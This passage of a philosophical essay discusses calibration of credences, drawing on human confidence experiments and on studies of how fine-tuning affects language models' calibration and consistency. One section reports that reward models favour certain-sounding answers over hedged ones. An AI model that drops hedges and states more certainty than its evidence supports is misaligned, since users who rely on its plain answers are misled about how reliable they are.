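Understating her confidence loses a woman as much money as overstating it, so she does best by reporting her actual credence. But the loss from a false report is small. With a dollar prize, if her credence is 0.75 and she says 90%, she loses about a cent.

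In *Confidence measurement in the light of signal detection theory* (2014), Massoni, Gajdos and Vergnaud compared this rule with two other methods. They showed 113 students in Paris two circles of dots for 0.7 seconds, then asked which contained more dots and how confident they were. Each student did this 100 times, with feedback. One group used the matching-probability rule. A second chose among payments based on a quadratic rule, like the one Herrmann and Levinstein describe. The third gave a number and earned nothing for its accuracy.

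The students were generally overconfident under all three rules. When they reported 100%, they were right 86.9% of the time. Payment therefore did not remove overconfidence, although someone who thinks the reports differed from the students' credences could say that the payments were too small to matter. The prize was ten euro cents, and the computer drew *q* between 40% and 100%, so a student with a credence of 0.75 who said 90% lost about a fifth of a cent on average.

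The choice of rule changed the confidence that students reported. Under the quadratic rule, they reported 100% confidence 40% of the time, compared with 23% under matching probability and 25% without payment. The unpaid reports also clustered at 75%, the scale's starting position. Every group saw the same kind of dots, so some of these differences must come from how the students reported their confidence.

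*In search of good probability assessors* (Hollard, Massoni and Vergnaud, 2016) compared the same kinds of rule on a perceptual task and a cognitive one. It concluded that matching probability was the best overall, but the unpaid rule also produced accurate reports. The quadratic rule reduced overconfidence, perhaps because it made people more honest, or perhaps because they disliked risk. In the version Massoni and colleagues used, a student who reported 50% received 7.5 cents whether or not she was right, and a quarter of the reports were exactly 50%.

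Paying people for accurate predictions can even increase overconfidence. *Overconfidence*, a study of gender, publicity and incentives, found that paying participants for correct predictions of their own performance raised their predictions by about 24% but their performance by only about 8%.

The strongest evidence that people's choices are less overconfident than their reports comes from Blavatskyy (2008), *Betting on own knowledge*. He gave 48 students in Zurich ten general-knowledge questions with five possible answers each, then offered them two ways to win 50 Swiss francs. They could have one of their ten answers picked at random and win if it was right, or they could play a lottery. The lottery's chance of winning was the share of questions they had answered correctly, though they didn't know it had been set that way. Someone with seven right answers therefore chose between two gambles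 that each had a 70% chance of winning. If she preferred to bet on her answers, she must have thought that more than seven were right.

Fourteen students (29%) bet on their answers, 31 (65%) chose the lottery, and three said the two were the same. The preference for the lottery suggests that the students who chose it were underconfident. Blavatskyy also measured the students' attitudes to risk and to unknown chances and found no link with their choices, but a modest link would have been hard to detect with so few students. Almost half of them also answered the questions about risk too inconsistently to have a single switching point. According to *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, people may bet on their own performance for reasons other than confidence in it. If the students simply enjoyed backing themselves, that would have drawn them towards betting, which makes their preference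 for the lottery more striking.

But Blavatskyy's students chose based on how many of the ten questions they thought they had got right. The Konstanz students underestimated their totals even on the quiz where they were too sure of individual answers, so they might have chosen his lottery too. His result shows that people are not overconfident in every choice they make about their own knowledge, but not that their credences in single answers are calibrated.

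Blavatskyy also describes a student whose reports were far from his credences. In an experiment by Cesarini and colleagues, participants gave 90% ranges for ten quantities and then earned money for correctly judging whether each range contained the true figure. The student anticipated this, so he gave nine enormously wide ranges and a single exact figure for the tenth quantity. Nine of his ten ranges would almost certainly be right, which made him almost perfectly calibrated on paper, but none of the ranges expressed a credence of 0.9.

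### If the reports are at fault

If reporting errors explained all of the apparent overconfidence, the quizzes would not support step 2 of the argument, that many of people's credences are badly calibrated. People would then not be a counterexample to the claim that credence requires good calibration. But this would not support the claim either, because everyone in a town might have well-calibrated credences without good calibration being part of what a credence is.

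The argument needs only some people whose credences are badly wrong, so the critics have to show that nearly everyone who reports bad numbers has sound credences. Random error and inflated reports probably explain much of the gap between confidence and accuracy in the quizzes. But if even a few people will pay 90 cents for tickets that pay $1 and win 75% of the time, and they dislike losing money as much as the rest of us, then some credences are miscalibrated.

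### Doubts about exact credences

The more radical view is that people have no numerical credences to report. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that people mostly believe things outright and don't keep track of probabilities, because this would be far too much work. To revise a probability properly, a person needs to know how likely the claim is given each combination of things she might learn. With ten possible pieces of evidence, each of which might turn out true or false, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations for every claim she might want to revise, and with thirty there are more than a billion.

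Richard Holton, in *Intention as a Model for Belief* (2014), also appeals to people's limits. He thinks people cope with uncertainty by considering a few possibilities and ignoring the rest. On his view, a traveller who thinks her keys are either in her coat or on the desk can look in both places without having a credence of, say, 0.6 that they are in her coat.

One reply to Harman is that a credence needn't be stored. People who use football teams to judge which of two German cities is larger probably had no opinion about most pairs until somebody asked. On this view, they don't need to store probabilities for a billion combinations. But if people form their confidence only when asked, it may depend on how the question is put.

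In an experiment described in *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994), people judged the probability that a death in the United States was due to various causes. On average, they put cancer at 18%, heart attack at 22% and other natural causes at 33%, for a total of 73%. Another group put the probability of death from any natural cause at 58%, which is 15 percentage points lower, even though the two figures cover the same deaths. Psychologists call this effect subadditivity. If everyone in both groups had coherent credences and reported them accurately, the averages should have agreed, apart from chance differences between the groups. Someone who doubts that people have exact credences can say that we would expect this result if people had no settled number to report.

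Random error offers another explanation. Suppose people judge a probability by recalling cases and counting how often the event occurred, but misremember each case with probability *d*. An event with true share *p* in memory will then seem to have an average share of

$$(1-d)\,p+d\,(1-p)=(1-2d)\,p+d$$

Each judgment adds an extra *d*, so three judgments of parts add 3*d* and a single judgment of the whole adds *d*. The sum of the judgments of the parts therefore exceeds the judgment of the whole by 2*d*. An error rate *d* of 7.5% would produce the 15-point excess.

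This explanation makes a prediction that we can test. For any two events *A* and *B*, the rules of probability require that

$$P(A)+P(B)-P(A\text{ and }B)-P(A\text{ or }B)=0$$

This rule has two judgments on each side, so the extra *d*'s cancel, and people's judgments should satisfy it on average even though they break other rules. Psychologists tested combinations of this kind and found that people's average judgments were indistinguishable from what the rules require. That is hard to explain if people make up numbers with no regard for probability. But this result doesn't make their credences coherent, because the error is in what they remember and not in how they report it. Someone who misremembers the cases really is too confident or not confident enough.

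### Imprecise credences

A milder doubt is that people have credences, but only imprecise ones. The whole range from 0.75 to 0.9 might best represent the woman's confidence in her answer, with no single number in it more correct than the others. If a researcher insists on one figure, she may say 90%. If she is right 75% of the time, her report looks 15 points too high, even though the range includes her actual accuracy.

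This complicates the price test. Someone whose credence is a range from 0.75 to 0.9 might refuse to pay more than 75 cents for the ticket because a higher price isn't clearly worth paying. So we can't tell from her refusal whether her credence is exactly 0.75 or a range that starts there. To find out, we could give her the ticket and ask what she would sell it for. If her credence is exactly 0.75, she should accept anything above 75 cents, but if it is the range, she might hold out for 90. People often ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it, even when there is no uncertainty, so the gap between the two prices would probably exaggerate how imprecise her credence is.

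In *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek give a reason not to let any such test decide whether someone has credences. They imagine a Zen monk who has no preferences. He doesn't care whether he wins a bet, so he has no betting prices, but he could still be more confident of rain than of snow. They argue that attempts to define degrees of belief through bets or preferences fail, and suggest treating degree of belief as a basic concept that we understand through its connections with other things. On this view, betting prices, reports and coherence are evidence of someone's credences, and a person can do badly on one of them and still have credences.

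This answers the argument from subadditivity, since breaking a rule of probability would no longer show that a person has no credences. It is less effective against Harman, who can accept that the concept of credence makes sense and still deny that people have many exact degrees of belief. To answer him, we need evidence that people have some graded state of belief.

### Graded confidence in perception and in animals

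The best evidence comes from very simple decisions. Massoni and colleagues use a standard model of how someone judges which circle has more dots. Her visual system produces a noisy signal *y*, which averages $+\mu$ if the right-hand circle has more dots and $-\mu$ if the left-hand one does, with a spread of $\sigma$. If the two are equally common, she should answer "right" when *y* is positive and "left" when it is negative. The probability that she has answered correctly depends on how far the signal is from zero:

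$$P(\text{correct}\mid y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2\mu|y|/\sigma^2}}$$

If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are both 1, a signal of 0.5 gives a probability of 73% and a signal of 2 gives 98%. So the signal that determines her answer also gives her a degree of confidence in it, and she doesn't need to store a table of probabilities.

The Paris students' confidence was fairly informative by this standard. If we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, the right one has the higher confidence about two times in three. An ideal observer with the same signals would have done six or seven points better. Harvey notes that some psychologists think people are only ever underconfident about what they perceive, which would suggest that perceptual confidence is different in kind from confidence about general knowledge. But the Paris students were overconfident about what they perceived, which counts against this view.

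Rats' behaviour is useful here because rats can't misreport a number. In *Neural correlates, computation and behavioural impact of decision confidence*, Adam Kepecs and colleagues (2008) trained rats to smell a mixture of two odours and go left or right for water, depending on which odour was stronger. The water came after a delay, during which a rat could give up and start a new trial. With easier mixtures, the rats gave up less often after correct choices but more often after wrong ones.

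The difficulty of the mixture alone can't explain this, because its effect depended on whether the rat had chosen correctly, which the rat had not yet been told. The signal model explains it well. With an easy mixture, the signal is usually far from zero on the correct side. The rat makes a mistake only when noise pushes the signal across zero, and then the signal usually lands just past zero, where confidence is low. The activity of some neurons in the rats' orbitofrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, followed the same pattern.

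This is good evidence of a graded state that tracks how likely a choice is to be right and guides what the animal does next. It isn't evidence that rats have exact credences, since how long a rat will wait is at best a rough measure of its confidence. It also doesn't refute Harman, whose calculation concerned the huge number of probabilities a person would need for all her beliefs. But the argument from human overconfidence concerns people's confidence in answers they have just given, which is the kind these experiments measure.

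In *Confidence reflects a noisy decision reliability estimate* (2023), Zoe Boundy-Singer and colleagues propose that people's confidence is a noisy estimate of how reliable their decision is. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), Michael, BenShushan and colleagues cite this work to support a simple explanation of the hard-easy effect, which is that noisy confidence falls less than accuracy as questions get harder, so overconfidence grows. If this is right, much of the random error is in people's confidence itself and not just in their reports of it. That error would then make their credences miscalibrated, which would support step 2 instead of undermining it.

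### If there are no exact credences

If Harman and Holton are right, step 1 of the argument is false as stated, since people don't have the numerical credences it attributes to them. People can still be surer of one thing than another, but a ranking without numbers can't be well or badly calibrated. Human overconfidence would then not be a counterexample to a calibration requirement, but the requirement also wouldn't apply to people.

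If credences are imprecise, the argument is weaker but still works. A small gap between a person's reports and her accuracy no longer shows much, because her range of credences may cover it, but large gaps are still evidence that credences exceed accuracy. Most participants in the 1977 study accepted a gamble worth taking only for someone at least 98% sure. Anyone whose range of credences included her actual accuracy would have had no clear reason to play, so most of them probably had credences, precise or not, well above their accuracy.

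## What fine-tuning does to the calibration of language models

Researchers can often test a language model before and after a stage of training to see what changed, whereas psychologists can only infer what made a person overconfident. Base models are well calibrated in many of these tests. Fine-tuning on human preferences often makes them overconfident, though other kinds of fine-tuning improve calibration. The results also depend on whether researchers measure a model's confidence by its token probabilities, the agreement among its sampled answers, or the confidence level written in its output.

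### Early findings, 2022–2023

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic's base models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. They compared the probability a model gave each option's letter with how often that option was right. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of questions, and calibration improved further when a few solved examples came before each question. When "none of the above" replaced the last option, accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

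Kadavath and colleagues also looked briefly at models that Anthropic had fine-tuned on human preferences. These models seemed very badly calibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three sets of questions. The researchers cautioned that heavier training might harm calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) described a similar loss of calibration after preference training, as Xiao, Hou and colleagues note in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025).

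The developers of many fine-tuned models don't reveal token probabilities. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) therefore sampled ten answers to each question from five such models and estimated each model's confidence from how often its answers agreed. They compared this estimate with the confidence the model stated when asked. These are the expected calibration errors for GPT-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time.

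| Questions | Sampled agreement | Stated confidence, one answer | Stated confidence, four answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.054 |
| Science | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.451 | 0.389 | 0.203 |

For the last column, the researchers asked the model for four answers with a probability for each, and counted only the one with the highest probability. This resembles asking people to list reasons they might be wrong.

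Stated confidence was not always better calibrated than sampled agreement. On the science questions, Claude 1's calibration error was 0.265 when it stated its confidence in a single answer and 0.216 with sampled agreement. Better calibration also did not make confidence much better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. On the trivia questions, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 0.869 on this measure with sampled agreement and 0.879 with stated confidence.

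### Why next-word training favours calibration

During training, a base model incurs a loss of −ln *q* when it gave a probability of *q* to the token that actually came next. Suppose it gives a certain token 70% in a large number of similar passages, but the token comes next in only 60% of them. If we count every other token as a single alternative, the average loss is

$$-0.6\ln 0.7-0.4\ln 0.3\approx 0.696$$

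A probability of 60% would give a loss of 0.673, the lowest possible. Whatever the frequency, the loss is lowest when the model's probability matches it, so training moves the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the text.

This explains why token probabilities tend to be calibrated. But a model can express one answer in many ways, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and it isn't obvious that the total probability of these phrasings will be calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proposes why it might be.

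Take all the questions on which the model's most likely answer, in any wording, has a total probability of *c*, and suppose this answer is right on a share *a* of them. Now multiply the probability of every wording of that answer by $e^{\tau}$ and rescale all the probabilities so that they still add up to 1. The average loss changes by

$$\ln\left(1-c+c\,e^{\tau}\right)-a\,\tau$$

The slope of this expression at $\tau=0$ is *c* − *a*. If the model is 70% confident and 60% accurate, the slope is positive, so a slightly negative $\tau$ reduces the loss. Unless *c* = *a*, a small change in $\tau$ in one direction will reduce the loss.

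Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They then assume that next-word training finds any such adjustment that is easy for the model to learn. The assumption is plausible, but they can prove only weaker versions of it.

The adjustment is easy only if the model has information about which answer it is likely to reach before it produces the first word. That seems realistic for a question about the capital of France, but much less so for a long arithmetic problem, where the answer depends on steps the model has yet to write. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expected base models to be calibrated when they answer at once, but not necessarily when they reason step by step.

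### Why rewards push probabilities towards the extremes

Rewards for correct answers work differently. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and A is right in 75% of the cases that the model can't tell apart. If the model answers A with probability *q* and earns one point for each correct answer, its average reward is

$$0.75\,q+0.25\,(1-q)=0.25+0.5\,q$$

If a model earns one point for each correct answer, and the evidence gives answer A a 75% chance of being correct and answer B a 25% chance, then answering A 75% of the time and B otherwise earns 0.625 points on average. Always answering A earns 0.75, the highest possible average. The reward therefore favours complete certainty where the evidence supports only 75%. Nakkiran and colleagues likewise see no reason to expect calibration from this kind of training, although their theory doesn't rule it out and they did not test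 its effect separately.

Training on human preferences can have a similar effect. If 70% of raters prefer one of two replies, a model that matched the raters would choose that reply 70% of the time. Xiao and colleagues report that fine-tuned models tend to choose it more often, which researchers call preference collapse. They argue that this bias carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the models put too much probability on one letter whether or not it is right.

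Calibration can be lost in this way while the ordering of answers survives. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so a probability of 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1, has log-odds of about 1.10. If fine-tuning multiplies the log-odds by 2.5, the probability becomes

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2.5\ln 3}}\approx 0.94$$

Dividing the new log-odds by 2.5 restores the probability to 0.75. A temperature of 2.5 does this for a choice between two options, because it divides the difference between their raw scores by 2.5. Here is the effect on a model that starts out perfectly calibrated.

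| Confidence before | Confidence after | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.73 | 60% |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 75% |
| 0.90 | 0.996 | 90% |

If the three levels are equally common, the model goes from being perfectly calibrated to being overconfident by 14 points. Its more confident answers are still more likely to be right than its less confident ones. If credence required good calibration, the model would lose its credences because of a change that a user could reverse by adjusting one setting.

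Fine-tuning rarely stretches a model's raw scores uniformly. With more than two options, even a uniform stretch can change which question the model is more confident about. Suppose a model splits its probability evenly between two answers to one question, and gives four answers to another question 0.45, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.15. Multiplying the differences between the raw scores by 2.5 leaves its confidence on the first question at 0.5 but raises it on the second from 0.45 to 0.75.

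Fine-tuning can also lose information. If answers that once had probabilities of 0.6 and 0.75 both end up at 0.94, no single temperature can separate them again. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) notes that temperature can only flatten or sharpen a model's existing probabilities. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024), Xie, Chen and colleagues instead let the temperature vary from token to token, which improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods.

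Rewards can affect a model's wording separately from its probabilities. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined a reward model, a network used in fine-tuning to score replies by how much people would probably like them. Plain answers scored 4.03 on average, answers that expressed certainty 0.82, and hedged answers −1.86. Fine-tuning with these scores would teach a model to leave out "I think" even where its token probabilities were low. Readers would probably take such an answer as certain, since people in the study relied on plain answers 86% of the time and on hedged ones 10% of the time. Raising the temperature did not correct the models' preference for confident wording.

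### Calibration over meanings

To test their explanation, Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using trivia and mathematics questions. They sampled 50 answers to each question and measured how often the answers agreed in meaning, so the results don't directly concern stated confidence.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Size made little difference, even for models with fewer than a billion parameters. Many of the fine-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

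The clearest comparison used three versions of Mistral 7B. The first was the base model. The second had gone through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example replies, using the same kind of loss as next-word training. The third had then gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. The DPO version was much worse calibrated than the other two. This fits the theory, which predicts calibration from training on next-word loss but not from preference training.

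In mathematics, base models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step, because reasoning improved their answers more than it increased agreement among them. The most common of the 50 sampled answers was almost always right, but it often had only a small lead over the rest. For example, if 60% of the samples agree on an answer and such answers are right 98% of the time, the model is underconfident by 38 percentage points.

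Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the mechanism more directly. They trained a small addition to each of several base models to predict the distribution of that model's final answers from the question alone. The models for which these predictions were good were also better calibrated. The addition didn't need to learn which answers were correct, so its success wasn't simply another measure of the model's accuracy.

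Nakkiran and colleagues blame the loss of calibration on "RL instruction-tuning" in the abstract of their 2025 preprint, and on "instruction-tuning procedures" in the version for ICLR 2026. The newer phrase covers DPO more naturally, but readers could take it to mean that every way of turning a base model into an assistant has this effect, which the results for Mistral 7B don't support.

Supervised fine-tuning can also harm calibration. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* that training on material a model already knew made it overconfident, while new material improved its calibration. This need not contradict the argument about loss, which concerns how well a model predicts text it hasn't been trained on. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that developers usually stop training a base model before its loss on new text starts to rise. If further training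 on familiar answers keeps raising the model's probabilities after that loss starts to rise, the model will become overconfident.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), however, found that fine-tuned versions of Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba, had better calibration and discrimination than the base versions, across model sizes and on all three of the study's measures of confidence. The disagreement may come from how researchers question base models. Nakkiran and colleagues put five solved examples before each question, and Kadavath and colleagues had found that examples of this kind improve calibration. Without such examples, a base model may not continue the text with an answer, and fine-tuning could then improve its calibration by making the task clear.

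Researchers who favour badly calibrated models can also make a problem look more general than it is, much like a quiz writer who favours misleading questions. Xiao and colleagues call poor calibration after preference training a universal problem, but they picked their four models partly because these were notably badly calibrated. They left out Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B, whose calibration was decent in their tests.

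### Stated confidence in eleven models

Michael and colleagues tested the stated confidence of eleven fine-tuned models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek. Five were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and six were chat models, which usually reply more directly. All date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for later models.

On average, the eleven models reported 88% confidence in their favoured answers and got 79% right, based on the study's published figures. The gap varied widely between the six sets of questions.

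| Questions | Average confidence | Share right | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law-school logic puzzles | 84.0% | 58.6% | 25 points |
| Spotting false answers | 68.9% | 52.1% | 17 points |
| True-or-false trivia | 92.4% | 82.0% | 10 points |
| Predicting lifespans | 60.6% | 53.4% | 7 points |
| School science | 91.0% | 96.2% | −5 points |
| Reading comprehension | 82.0% | 94.4% | −12 points |

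If all six sets count equally, average confidence is about 80% and accuracy 73%, so the models are overconfident overall by 7 points instead of 9.

Calibration also varied widely between models, which averages don't show. On the logic puzzles, GPT-4o was right 36% of the time and reported 86% confidence, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 97% of the time and reported 98%. OpenAI's o3 was also right 97% of the time but reported only 82%. These figures come from just 86 puzzles, because the researchers kept only the questions that every model answered in a usable form.

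The models were overconfident on hard sets and underconfident on easy ones, but the sets differed in subject and format as well as difficulty. To vary difficulty alone, Michael and colleagues devised a test called LifeEval. The model learns a person's sex and an age that the person has reached, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. If it guesses age *k* with a margin of *r* years, the researchers can calculate the actual probability from American life tables:

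$$\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i$$

Here $S_i$ is the probability that the person lives to age *i*, given their sex and current age, and $q_i$ is the probability that someone of that sex who reaches age *i* dies at that age.

With a margin of one year, the models reported 34.2% confidence on average, but the actual probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they reported 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. So the models show the hard-easy effect, as people do. The researchers made the task harder only by narrowing the margin, so misleading questions can't explain the effect. The models could give any probability from 0 to 1, so a scale that starts at 50% can't explain it either.

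The reasoning models did much better than the chat models.

| LifeEval | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Average actual probability | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with actual probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |

The chat and reasoning models guessed ages about equally well, so nearly all the difference between them came from the confidence they reported. Claude Haiku 3, a chat model, reported about 80% on average and hardly changed this for harder questions, so its overconfidence rose by about ten points for every ten-point fall in the best achievable probability. The chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their reports, compared with 61% for the reasoning models.

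Some models may have memorised the life tables, which are public. Michael and colleagues used another language model to check the written reasoning for signs of this. They found strong evidence in more than 70% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from o3. But they found it in fewer than 1% of the responses from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, and these reasoning models still had calibration errors of only 0.040 and 0.063. Memorisation probably explains some of the reasoning models' advantage on LifeEval, but not all of it.

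Reasoning models were not well calibrated on every task. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged answers supplied by the researchers, its reported confidence averaged 96%, but only 52% of the answers were correct. The comparison with chat models can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two groups differ in other ways, such as model size. The study also included no base models, so it can't show how much of the overconfidence came from fine-tuning.

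For GPT-4o and two Llama models, Michael and colleagues could also read the token probabilities, which tended to be higher than stated confidence and slightly worse calibrated. But the models had written out their reasoning first, which distorts the comparison. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, the token "C" is very likely to come next. Its probability mostly measures how reliably the model repeats its conclusion, and may be only weak evidence that the conclusion is right.

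### Fine-tuning that improves calibration

Xiao and colleagues recalibrated the token probabilities of their four models by fine-tuning the models again on 3,000 multiple-choice questions and their correct answers. They then tested the models on new questions from the same sources.

| Model | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
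| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 0.195 | 0.024 | 62% | 64% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.038 | 43% | 45% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.054 | 62% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.065 | 63% | 65% |

Calibration also improved on a set of science questions not used in training. On that set, however, adjusting the temperature alone improved calibration slightly more for two of the models, Llama and Vicuna. The extra training was therefore not always necessary for better calibration, although it also made the models more accurate, which adjusting the temperature can't do.

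More intensive training raised the Llama model's accuracy to 83% but left its calibration error at 0.090. When Xiao and colleagues instead trained a model only to reduce its calibration error, the error fell almost to zero, but the model answered 25% of the four-option questions correctly, no better than guessing.

Researchers have also used a base model to correct most of the miscalibration in two fine-tuned models without knowing which answers were right. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used a small base model, Gemma 3 12B, to recalibrate GPT-4o, and reduced its calibration error from 0.212 to 0.070. For a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the same method reduced the error from 0.252 to 0.054.

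Correcting token probabilities doesn't by itself change the confidence a model states, so improving stated confidence requires a different method. In *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) measured how often answers were correct at a given level of agreement among samples, then trained the model to state roughly that percentage. If 80% of the samples agreed, for instance, and such answers were right 65% of the time, the model would learn to say about 65%.

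Before this training, GPT-4.1 mini mostly reported confidence levels such as 85%, 90% or 95%. Afterwards, its reports varied more and matched its accuracy much better. The table shows its results on new questions from the subjects it was trained on. A discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Questions | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | Discrimination before | Discrimination after |
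|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic subjects | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| School mathematics | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Trivia | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The model's sampled answers already carried information about which of them were likely to be right, and the training brought more of that information into its stated confidence. The model had not simply learned more answers, because its accuracy hardly changed. It also had not just learned to report lower numbers, because lowering every report by the same rule would not have improved discrimination. A researcher who looked only at the model's original confidence reports on mathematics would have found almost no connection with whether its answers were correct.

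The gains were smaller on unfamiliar subjects. After the model was trained on all three sets of questions together, its calibration error fell from 0.23 to 0.18 on medical questions and from 0.33 to 0.20 on legal ones. On questions about common misconceptions, the error rose from 0.10 to 0.18, although the model's confidence became better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues also trained the model to say which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. Training on one task didn't improve the other, as it should have if both drew on the same estimate of confidence. The model may have learned a separate way of reporting confidence for each task, much as people who train on one kind of probability question often improve little on others. Training on the two tasks together worked better, reducing the calibration error to 0.15 on both the medical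 and the legal questions.

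## Whether a language model's confidence predicts its choices and obeys the probability rules

Users can sometimes fix a fine-tuned model's calibration by changing one setting, which suggests that calibration is weak evidence about whether the model has credences. Ramsey's account provides a better test. If a model has some degree of confidence that a patient is ill, that confidence should affect the probability it states, its advice about testing him and its advice about betting on the result. Its confidence in related claims should also be at least roughly coherent, because coherence helps to determine how strong a credence is.

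### One number behind sixteen responses

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single degree of confidence could explain a model's responses to very different requests. They gave nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, 500 cases in each of three domains:

- In kidney disease screening, the model reads a patient's profile and judges whether he has chronic kidney disease.
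- In Werewolf, a game in which most players try to work out who the secret werewolves are, it reads a transcript and judges whether a particular player is one.
- In social science, it reads about a survey experiment and judges whether the average result was higher in one condition than in the other.

For each case they collected 16 responses. Three are about probability: a number, a choice from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice among five ranges. The other 13 are decisions, such as whether to screen a patient. For one of these, the model is asked only for the decision. For the other 12, it is also given a rule for deciding, which may be a probability threshold, a bet, or a statement of how much worse it is to miss an ill patient than to screen a healthy one.

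Smolin and Wilder matched the three kinds of rule. If *p* is the probability of the event, a bet that wins *r* points if the event happens and loses one point if it doesn't is worth accepting when

$$p\,r-(1-p)\ge 0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\ge\frac{1}{r+1}$$

The threshold is 20% when *r* = 4, and also when missing an ill patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one. A model that is 30% confident of disease should therefore act under all three versions of this rule, but under none of the versions with a 33.3% threshold.

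They then supposed that one hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 responses to a case. The probability that the model states should equal *z* on average. The log-odds of taking an action should rise in a straight line with the log-odds of *z*:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{act})}{1-P(\text{act})}=\alpha+\beta\,\ln\frac{z}{1-z},\qquad \beta>0$$

Smolin and Wilder require that a higher *z* always make the action more likely. If they had allowed any link between *z* and the responses, one number could have encoded all 16 responses, however chaotic they were. The action becomes more likely than not at a particular value of *z*, the switching point, and *β* measures how sharply the behaviour changes there. If the switching point is 0.2, a model with *z* = 0.3 acts 75% of the time when *β* is 2, and more than 99% of the time when *β* is 10.

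Smolin and Wilder estimated these quantities on most of the cases and kept a fifth for testing. For each test case, they inferred *z* from the three probability responses and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the probability responses.

For the strongest models, the predictions put two cases with different responses in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They also accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in responses. Weaker models were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden number to the analysis made almost no difference, so the strong models' responses don't seem to depend on two separate kinds of confidence. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the improvement over chance that all the other responses gave together.

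In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder predicted kinds of decisions that the analysis had not been fitted to. They fitted it to two of the three kinds of rule and tested it on the third, did the same with the three domains, and then changed both the rule and the domain at once. Predictions for the strongest models remained accurate, so a strong model's decisions about kidney patients can be used to predict fairly well how it will bet on werewolves. Predictions for weaker models became much worse.

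### Switching points and true outcomes

The switching points work like the price test for people. Suppose a model stated double its real confidence. If it were told to screen patients at a probability of 20%, it would start screening when its stated probability reached 40%, so Smolin and Wilder would find a switching point of about 0.4.

For GPT-5.6 Terra, the switching points were close to the instructed thresholds, and the kind of rule made little difference. Weaker models often had different switching points for rules that should have had the same one, and tended to need more confidence to accept a bet than to act under the other rules. Their decisions still varied with *z*, so Smolin and Wilder suggest that they have degrees of belief but don't hold them directly as probabilities. The problem of scale arises here too, because we can tell when such a model is more confident but not which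 number to give its confidence. A reluctance to gamble could also explain the higher switching points for bets.

Smolin and Wilder partly avoid Herrmann and Levinstein's worry that a model may not care about money, because they ask the model what it would recommend and state the gains and losses in the question. The model only has to apply the rule, whether or not it wants points, so the test doesn't show it pursuing its own aim, as Ramsey's traveller does when he walks across a field to ask the way.

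These results could all hold even if the inferred numbers were badly calibrated. Suppose a model has a *z* of 0.6 for each of 100 patients, of whom only 20 have kidney disease. If it states 60% for each patient, screens whenever the screening threshold is below 60%, and accepts every bet worth taking at that probability, its decisions will be perfectly predictable even though it is overconfident by 40 percentage points.

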